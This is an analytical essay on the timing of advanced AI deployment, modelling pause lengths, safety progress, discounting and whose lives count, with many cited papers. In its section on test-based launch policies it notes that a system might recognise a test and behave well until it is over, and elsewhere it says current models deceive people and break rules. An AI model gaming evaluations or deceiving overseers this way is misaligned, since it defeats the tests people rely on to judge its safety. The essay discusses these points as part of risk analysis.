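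Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations. The line between developing a system and launching it has also become less clear, because companies now use new models for their own research before they release them. Studying a system can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If unreleased systems make the world more dangerous, the pause should be shorter. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, doubling the death rate during the pause cuts its best length from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

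### Letting test results decide

People can test the system and use the results to decide when to launch, rather than choosing a date in advance. Bostrom models this as a policy of launching after good results and continuing to work after bad ones.

In this model, the developer does not know how dangerous the new system is. Its initial risk of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test. A system with a 40% risk fails the test 40% of the time.

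At the fastest rate in the table, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk is 40%. If the system passes, the developer's estimate falls to 24%, because safer systems pass more often. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. A developer willing to accept a 30% risk would launch after a pass and wait after a failure. One test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but repeated tests are quite good at identifying very dangerous systems.

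If the system is available now and safety follows the schedule above, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years for an initial risk of 1% and 8.9 years for 99%. Over all seven possibilities, testing increases the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety instead improves by 10% a year in the third period, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk. In both scenarios, the policy is about 3% to 4% better than a fixed date on Bostrom's measure of value, because people wait longer when the system needs it.

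The policy works only if dangerous systems fail the test more often than safe ones. If a system recognises the test and behaves well until it is over, a pass is no evidence of safety. The test would then be worse than no test, because the developer would believe the risk is 24% when it is still 40%. Bostrom points out that the policy also requires people who will delay a valuable product when the results are bad.

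### What is known about the rate

Measuring λ directly would require knowing the risk at two different dates, and even the risk at one date is a matter of judgement. The closest substitute is an expert's estimate of the risk under different amounts of preparation.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes scenarios with decreasing political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which has the least political will.

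If ten years of extra time explained that whole difference, the risk would fall by about 21% a year. But Plan A also includes cooperation between governments and a large investment in safety, so the effect of time alone must be smaller. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay on such a slowdown, argues that the amount of useful safety work matters more than the number of years. Five years with 40% of researchers working on safety provide twice as much of that work as ten years with 10%.

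Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about λ. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and he has said that an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks that small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them.

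Suppose making the risk very small means cutting it to a tenth. To do that in two years, the risk must fall by about 68% a year (λ), while doing it in ten years requires a fall of about 21% a year. The 68% rate is close to Bostrom's fastest, which he expects to last only weeks or months. Lifland's view therefore seems more plausible, unless AI makes safety research much faster.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough for much more powerful ones. If those systems need a new kind of solution, the present rate of improvement is a poor guide to how long finding it will take.

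How much safety extra time buys also depends on the pace of AI development. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

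Faster development leaves less time for safety work before advanced AI arrives. Suppose advanced AI would pose a 20% risk if it arrived today, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year. If faster development brings the arrival forward from six years away to three, the risk on arrival rises from 10.6% to 14.6%. An extra year of safety work would then lower the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 at the old pace.

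If safety research also doubles its speed, the risk falls by 19% a year and still reaches 10.6% by the earlier date. An extra year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. So METR's finding makes a year of delay more valuable in both cases, although the risk at launch is much greater in the first case.

There is some evidence that AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities research. Developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder for tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in a METR study. Models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical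 arguments.

Designing good tests is an important part of safety research, so these results suggest that the burst of progress could be smaller than Bostrom expects. But they describe the models of autumn 2026 and may soon be out of date, as suggested by the study's title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it down. If it did keep accelerating, developers might have only a short time with systems that are strong enough to help with safety but not yet strong enough to take over. That would make a pause during that time especially valuable.

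### Why a delay might achieve little or do harm

Safety researchers learn most from the systems they are trying to make safe, so a pause in building stronger systems may slow them down too. This is a better argument for pausing late than for never pausing, because even slow safety progress can be worth waiting for. If the AI risk is 20% and the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting lowers the total risk as long as the AI risk falls each year by more than about 0.4% of its current level. Researchers also have plenty to study already, since the models of 2026 deceive people and break rules.

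If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI capabilities could jump when it ends. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and that society would have no chance to get used to the systems in between. In an extreme case, people could eventually run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If computing power doubled every year, there would be 32 times as much after a five-year pause but only 12% more after a two-month pause. Governments could also limit how much of that power developers use when they resume. The objection is therefore serious for a long pause that doesn't limit chip production, but minor for a pause of a few months.

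Less careful developers may catch up during a pause. Suppose a careful company has a system with a 20% risk, and six months of work would lower that to 15%. During those months a rival might launch a system with a 40% risk. If the chance of this is 10%, the overall risk with the pause is 17.5%, and the pause is worthwhile. If it is 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the company would have done better to launch. Pausing and launching are equally risky when the chance is 20%.

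How serious this is depends on who pauses. Bostrom compares three possibilities:

- A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but the lead is probably only a few months.
- A government can impose a moratorium. It can last longer, but an exception for national security could move AI development into the military, where there may be less openness and less competent safety work.
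- Countries can agree on a prohibition. If they can verify it, nobody gains by cheating. If they can't, development may continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Strict enforcement could also give some authority dangerous powers, and it would make a permanent ban more likely.

Companies could do the first of these without waiting for a law. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a safety plan for this situation, assumes that a responsible company leads and is willing to slow down for several months. If safety needs many years, several months is not nearly enough. Lifland therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling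 behind.

Amodei agrees that the United States should seek coordination with China, but he opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The example of the careful company suggests that he and supporters of a pause could both be right, but about different lengths of delay. A delay of a few months may shrink the American lead only slightly, while one of several years would be reckless without an agreement that China kept.

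Developers may also waste the extra time. Researchers freed by a pause could spend it preparing more capable models. Regulation may consist of paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. People may ignore the next warning if they pause early and see no benefit, or if they hear warnings and see no catastrophe. These are good reasons to combine a delay with specific work, such as testing, better security and a larger share of computing power for safety research. Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good by increasing funding for such work.

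### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait after each major advance in AI. According to the passage quoted by Lifland, a company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building generation after generation of successors without people understanding or controlling the process.

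The rule resembles a series of short, late pauses of the kind Bostrom recommends. Developers could study the new system and, as Amodei words the proposal, use it for safety research, but they could not immediately use it to build the next one.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also delayed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland puts that delay at six weeks and uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay powerful AI. The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that they apply throughout the rapid phase of progress. The last two columns convert Lifland's median delays into percentage points of AI risk, starting from 20%.

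| Measure | Delay to powerful AI | Risk removed if λ is 10% | Risk removed if λ is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.9 points | 6 to 8 points |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 4 weeks | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 to 0.02 points | 0.1 to 0.2 points |

For the waiting periods, powerful AI means AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The waiting periods would delay AI that fully automates AI research by less, about two months for the 60-to-90-day period and two weeks for the 14-day period. For the training run, Lifland estimates the delay to dangerous capabilities in general, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Delaying a training run gains so little time because the company's other research continues.

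Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability, which he thinks is optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop.

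The longer waiting period looks worthwhile on any of these numbers. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the delay removes about 25 times as much risk as it adds, even if safety improves by only 10% a year. But even at the fastest rate in the table, it would only reduce an initial risk of 20% to about 12%. Lifland supports the proposal as a first step but wants a longer period. He thinks even Anthropic's 14 days would be useful practice.

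In addition to the waiting period, Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a law letting the government block training or deployment when a model becomes more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. The length of a delay would then depend on evidence, as in Bostrom's testing policy. Lifland also supports letting the government block dangerous models, but he expects disputes over when to do so because the science of risk assessment is still poor. To slow development, he would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Nobody would have to judge a model's safety to apply such a limit, but it would slow safe models as much as dangerous ones.

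## How discounting and the value of extra wealth change the answer

Slowing AI postpones the wealth it would create, and lasting stagnation would prevent much of that wealth from ever being created. How bad this is depends partly on value judgements about how much extra wealth improves an already comfortable life and how much less a benefit counts because it comes later.

### What extra wealth is worth

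When someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if utility curvature (γ) is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

Comparing wealth with survival also requires a value for being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; journal version 2024) starts from the roughly $10 million that Americans commonly put on the life of a 40-year-old. That is $250,000 for each of the 40 years the person might still live. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

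The table uses Jones's formulas to score a year of life at different levels of consumption. Being dead scores 0, and a year at today's average American consumption scores 6.

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, nobody can score above 7, however rich the world becomes. If the world stayed at today's American income forever, the share of value lost (L) compared with a limitlessly rich world would be at most a seventh, or about 14%. If γ is 3, L would be about 8%.

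The earlier comparison between building AI now and never building it assumed that L was 80%. If L is 14% and the chance of stagnation is still 50%, never building AI scores 93 and building it now scores 90. So anyone who thinks stagnation would destroy most of the future's value must cite harms other than lost income, such as shorter lives or continued exposure to engineered pandemics.

One good objection to the ceiling of 7 is that new products may raise it. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary that extends Jones's work, cites Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If new products raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, a world stuck at today's level would lose 57% of the possible value instead of 14%. The loss from stagnation therefore depends heavily on whether future wealth would buy more of what people already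 have or things nobody can buy yet.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner note that most estimates of γ, as a measure of individual risk aversion, are above 1. They also warn that people's willingness to shift spending from one year to another may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

### When to switch off a dangerous AI

In Jones's simplest model, AI is a machine that people can run for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g, but each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. If people run it for T years and survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

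One more year of AI raises consumption in every later year by g, which Jones sets at 10%. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those later years, each worth some multiple v of a year's consumption. People should therefore keep AI running as long as δ × v is below g, and stop when

v = g ÷ δ

If δ is 1%, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. It is worth six now. This value, v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How long v takes to rise from six to ten depends on γ.

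| γ | Years of use if δ is 1% | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use if δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | None |

With γ at 1, people should accept a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. With γ at 2, they should stop using AI after four and a half years. If the yearly risk δ is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch AI on. They should switch it on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, and nobody can estimate AI risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below such a threshold.

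Poorer people should accept more risk. If γ is 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would use AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone with twice the average would refuse any risk above 0.8%. In his interview with SIEPR, Jones says that poor countries might therefore tolerate more AI risk than rich ones, and that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more than the average person. But the formula can't settle what poor countries should accept, because with γ at 2 it absurdly gives life a negative value for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year.

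In the model, the discount rate has no effect on the answer. The size of the population doesn't affect it either, according to a summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy. Both the gain and the loss apply to every person in every future year, so giving later years less weight shrinks them equally. This holds only because the model puts all the growth and all the risk at the start. In a more realistic model, some benefits and dangers would come later than others.

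### Giving later benefits less weight

With a pure time preference of 1% a year, a benefit that arrives in a hundred years counts about 37% as much as the same benefit today, and at 3% a year it counts 5% as much. This matters for stagnation because growth would slow gradually without AI, and most of the risk comes after 2100. At 1%, a year of stagnation in 2150 counts 29% as much as one now, and at 3% it counts 2% as much.

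Governments use discount rates too. Houlden reports that the White House had endorsed a rate of 2% and the United Kingdom one of 3.5%, and bases his range of 2% to 4% on them. But these rates apply to money. They include an allowance for future people being richer, so that an extra dollar does less for them. The standard formula is

discount rate for money = pure time preference + γ × growth rate

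If γ is 1 and governments expect 2% growth, the British rate of 3.5% includes 2% for growth and 1.5% for pure time preference and similar reasons. In a stagnant world nobody gets richer, so the allowance for growth disappears. A planner who kept using 3.5% would give too little weight to the people living through the stagnation.

Background risk has the same effect as pure time preference. As Houlden points out, if humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year for reasons unrelated to AI, a benefit next year is worth 1% less in expectation, even to someone who cares about all years equally.

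### If growth would otherwise stop

Without AI, consumption in Jones's simple model never grows. The model therefore already describes a stagnant world, which makes it unusually favourable to AI.

Houlden instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year whenever AI is off. With AI growth of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 1.01, the best period of AI use then falls from 37 years to 15. (The first figure is 37 instead of 40 because of the slightly higher γ.) With γ at 2 or 3, the best period falls to zero.

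Ordinary growth weakens the argument for AI because AI then adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and the gains go to people who would have become richer anyway. If γ is 2 and the discount rate is 2%, the benefit of the first year of AI is 1.7 times the expected loss from extinction risk when the world is stagnant, but only 0.6 times when the world is growing. Ordinary growth matters less if AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year.

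Jones's second model is closer to the choice between building advanced AI now and never building it. People either adopt AI permanently or never do, and its danger is a single risk at the start, like P, the risk of AI catastrophe. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. The model assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and that wellbeing counts for 2% less for each year further into the future. Half of this discount reflects pure time preference, adjusted for births, and the other half reflects deaths.

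The table gives Jones's results for a growing world and adds results from the same formula for a world with no growth without AI. The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | Highest acceptable P if the world otherwise grows | If the world otherwise stagnates | Growing world, AI halves deaths | Stagnant world, AI halves deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 44% | 57% | 63% |
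| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 27% | 30% |

With γ at 2 or 3, stagnation makes people willing to accept two and a half to four times as much risk, but they accept little risk without it. If γ is 2, complete stagnation raises the limit from just below 5% to just above 10%. Many AI researchers estimate the risk at 5%, and Carlsmith's original reasoning implies 10% if advanced AI is certain to arrive. Taking the incidents of 2026 into account raises that second estimate to 19%, which is above the limit even with complete stagnation.

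Even the 12% limit is too high for a realistic slowdown, because it is based on growth stopping at once. If growth instead starts at 1% a year and slows as it would with a constant number of researchers, the limit is about 9%. MacAskill's figures imply a 52% chance of stagnation this century without transformative AI. If that is the chance that stagnation starts immediately, and growth is otherwise 2% a year, the limit is also about 9%. With Lifland's 25% chance, it is about 7%.

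If γ is 2, the speed of AI-driven growth has surprisingly little effect on how much risk is acceptable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes economists as divided between models in which AI growth becomes explosive and models in which bottlenecks hold it back. If the world would otherwise stagnate, the highest acceptable risk is 11% when AI brings growth of 5%, 12% when it brings 10%, and 14% when it brings infinite wealth at once. The figures are close because people soon get so near the ceiling on well-being that further growth hardly matters. If γ is 1 or less, instant infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and prefers higher values of γ partly for that reason.

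Growiec and Prettner get far lower limits from a similar model. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, AI growth of 30% and ordinary growth of 1.75%, the highest acceptable risk is only 0.28%. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) Setting ordinary growth to zero raises the limit to 0.38%.

This extreme caution comes from the value they place on life. Their results correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum needed for survival, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's figure of six years, and their other numbers unchanged, the limit would be about 16%. Jones's figure is a much better fit for the evidence on what people will pay for safety. Quoting an "acceptable risk" without the value of life it assumes can therefore be misleading.

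### Patience and stagnation

In Jones's second model, people who care more about the future accept less risk if the world would keep growing without AI, but more risk if it would stagnate. The table shows the highest acceptable risk with γ at 2 and no change in the death rate.

| Yearly discount on future wellbeing | World grows by 2% without AI | World stagnates without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 13.7% |
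| 2% | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 10.0% |

If the economy would keep growing without AI, AI only brings forward wealth that people would eventually have anyway. A patient planner doesn't mind waiting for it and won't risk extinction to get it sooner. If the economy would stagnate without AI, people would never get that wealth, and the more weight the planner gives to the distant future, the more this permanent loss counts. A patient planner's willingness to gamble on AI therefore depends mainly on whether growth would continue without it.

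The stagnation has to be permanent for this to work. A planner with a discount rate of 2% would see almost no difference between permanent stagnation and one that ended after 600 years, because years so far away count for almost nothing. But someone with no pure time preference who expected humanity to last millions of years would see a 600-year stagnation as a brief interruption. Avoiding it would then justify very little extinction risk, unless the stagnation itself made extinction more likely.

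A high discount rate can also make AI look attractive despite a danger that appears only later, because it gives the eventual disaster little weight. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that works well at first but is certain to cause extinction eventually. With γ at 1 and AI growth of 30%, a planner with a discount rate of 5% would accept this AI if extinction were at least 30 years away. The minimum rises to 85 years at a discount rate of 1% and to about 267 years at 0.2%.

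### Longer lives instead of more wealth

AI that brought 10% growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. In Jones's second model, such cures would raise the acceptable risk far more than any amount of wealth would. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200. In a world that otherwise kept growing, the acceptable risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 27% with γ at 3.

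The effect is so large because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do. With 1% pure time preference and a 1% death rate, a person's future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 good years. Halving the death rate to 0.5% raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as 50 years for certain, so it makes sense to accept a risk of up to 25%, even if AI makes nobody richer.

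Less discounting makes this effect even stronger. Jones considers a case in which future wellbeing counts for only 0.55% less each year before AI and 0.05% less after it, and finds that people should accept a risk of about 91%. Relying heavily on that number would be misleading, because the example keeps the birth rate constant while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever.

In a second example, Jones keeps the number of births fixed and ignores discounting. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%.

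These results assume that only AI can halve the death rate. If ordinary medicine would do so fifty years later than AI, the 25% limit falls to about 16%, and if the delay were only twenty years, it falls to about 8%. The argument for speed therefore depends more on whether medicine would stagnate than on whether the economy would. Bloom and colleagues' finding that progress against cancer and heart disease takes more and more researchers is more relevant than GDP forecasts.

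Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk than is optimal in his model.

### When waiting makes AI safer

The limits so far apply to a choice between developing AI now and never developing it. Houlden also considers pausing first, while the yearly risk from AI falls. He assumes economic growth of 30% with AI and 2% without it, and a yearly AI risk that starts at 1%.

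A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10% is worthwhile in only some of Houlden's cases. Those cases all have γ close to 1 and either a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses in the other cases are around 0.4%. When Houlden lets people choose the length of the pause, and each year of it cuts the yearly risk by 10%, his examples include pauses of 5 and 13 years. His original table lists no pause as the best choice when γ is 2 or 3.

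In August 2025 Houlden announced an error in the code behind the table of best pauses. The code had found pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not always the best overall. He left the old table in place and linked to new code, which finds that some pause is worthwhile in additional cases. The original table is therefore poor evidence against pausing.

Houlden's model also lets people enjoy AI for a few years and then switch it off. Someone with a high γ would switch it off quickly and face little total risk, so a pause could reduce that risk only slightly. A pause would help more if the main danger comes once, when people deploy advanced AI.

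Jones's second model can include such a pause. Suppose the world is stagnant while people wait, and there is no background risk. If r is the yearly discount on future wellbeing and M is the highest risk acceptable in a choice between now and never, the best time to launch is when

P = r × M ÷ (r + λ)

If safety never improves (λ = 0), this equals M. The faster safety improves, the lower the risk should be before launch. The table assumes that AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

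| Assumptions | Highest risk acceptable if the choice is now or never | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01, r = 2% | 44% | 10 years | 7.1% |
| γ = 2, r = 2% | 12% | 22 years | 1.9% |
| γ = 3, r = 2% | 7.0% | 27 years | 1.1% |
| γ = 2, r = 5% | 10% | 17 years | 3.2% |
| γ = 2, r = 2%, AI halves deaths | 34% | 12 years | 5.5% |

Even in a completely stagnant world, the best policy in every row is to wait at least ten years, though in the first and last rows launching at once would be better than never launching. The case for waiting assumes that the delay ends and that people use it to make AI safer.

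γ matters more when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, someone with a γ near 1 should launch immediately, while someone with a γ of 2 should wait about ninety years. Background risk would shorten that wait considerably.

### What safety is worth in money

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

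How much of that to spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% extinction risk ten years from now, and half of it can't be removed by any amount of money. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even at that price, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

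Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the effectiveness of spending is as poorly known as λ. But a risk of 1% is well below most estimates of P, and a higher risk would usually justify spending more.

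In slides from August 2025, Jones concludes that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion. An article in DT Next puts one measure of actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

A delay also costs money, because customers have to wait for better AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates this cost for a scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under one policy, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its usual development path and continues the safety work with the extra computing power it has gained in the meantime. This lowers the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

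The paper does not weigh the lost services against the lower risk, but Jones's figures allow the comparison. Customers lose the equivalent of about eight months of AI services. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its risk by 67 percentage points is worth about 120 years of consumption to an average American. The loss would outweigh this benefit only if a year of AI services were worth more than about 180 years of today's consumption. Even cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth nearly two years of consumption.

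## Whose lives count

Each year without advanced AI, people die of diseases that AI might have cured. An AI catastrophe would also kill people, and it would prevent future generations from being born. How long to wait for a safer launch therefore depends on whether those possible future lives count.

### If future people count equally

On the total view, possible people count as much as anyone else. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many there could be. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, it would have 10^23 people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If the civilisation ran simulated minds on computers instead, the number would be about 10^29 lives a second.

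Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument so far seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use these stars for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. This comparison does not depend on the estimated numbers of stars and people, because they cancel out.

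This argument requires a rate of pure time preference close to zero. At 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year loses 1% of its value, so removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delay, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* explains. People often use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction instead.

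For someone who holds the total view and has no time preference, a stagnation that eventually ends is hardly a loss in itself. The 600 years that Lifland expects would be about 0.00006% of a billion-year future, and even ten thousand years would be only 0.001%. The danger is that humanity might go extinct before the stagnation ends, since a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 45% over 600 years.

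On the total view, a stagnation that never ended would be nearly as bad as extinction. Ten billion people on Earth are one ten-trillionth of the population that Bostrom imagines, and he counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe. The share of value lost (L) is therefore close to 100%. Jones's approach gave only about 14% for γ = 2, because it measured how much better off each person could be. Extra income adds less and less to a comfortable life, but on the total view each extra happy person adds as much value as the one before.

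A ban that lasted forever would therefore be a disaster on the total view. A ban with a 50% chance of causing permanent stagnation would be worse than launching AI at a 20% risk of catastrophe. But few stagnations would be permanent. Lifland thinks less than 2% would last even ten thousand years, so most of the harm would come from background risk.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a rough rule for people who want to minimise existential risk. Delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to hurt if it is low. The rule can fail because a high risk from AI is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it.

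### If only people alive today count

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence adopts the person-affecting view. This surprised readers who knew him for his work on the distant future, but he had discussed that view in 2003. He argued then that someone who holds it should put more emphasis on speed, since advanced technology can only help people who are still alive when it arrives.

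The simplest calculation in the 2026 paper compares launching AI now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly the difference between a life expectancy of 73 and a median age a little over 30. Suppose that successful AI keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people would then die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. Launching AI raises average life expectancy if

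(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when P is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching AI stops raising average life expectancy. He does not consider that risk acceptable, and has said it would be misleading to read his result that way. The calculation ignores who gains and who loses, treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, and leaves out the option of waiting. He also says that even his more detailed models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

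P is also narrower in this calculation because it covers only deaths. An AI takeover that killed half of humanity would count half as much as extinction. On the total view, a takeover that left the survivors powerless forever could count as much as extinction, depending on how good the AI-run future was.

### How long they should wait

If safety improves with time, people now alive can gain by waiting even when launching at once would raise their life expectancy. Let d be the yearly death rate before AI and e the death rate after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when

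P = (d − e) ÷ (d + λ)

This resembles Binder's rule for humanity's survival, but with individual death rates in place of background risk. Bostrom sets d at 2.5% and e at 0.07%. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. Assuming a background risk of 0.1% a year, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait until it fell to about 1%.

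Binder (2021) concludes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than are best for humanity. Suppose a selfish developer will launch at any risk below 19%. A technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% could lead this developer to launch immediately instead of continuing to work on safety.

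The table shows the best delays in Bostrom's paper when safety work lowers AI risk by 10% a year. Each row after the first adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% pure time preference | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
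| People dislike gambling with their lifespan | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

So even on the person-affecting view, a 50% risk justifies waiting for years. The case for an immediate launch is strongest when the risk is already low or safety work is achieving very little.

Time preference reduces the value of the extra centuries that AI might bring, so people are less willing to risk the years they already have. With a 3% time preference, 40 years of expected life count as about 18, and 1,400 years count as 33. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%. But time preference also makes people impatient for a better life, which is a reason to launch sooner.

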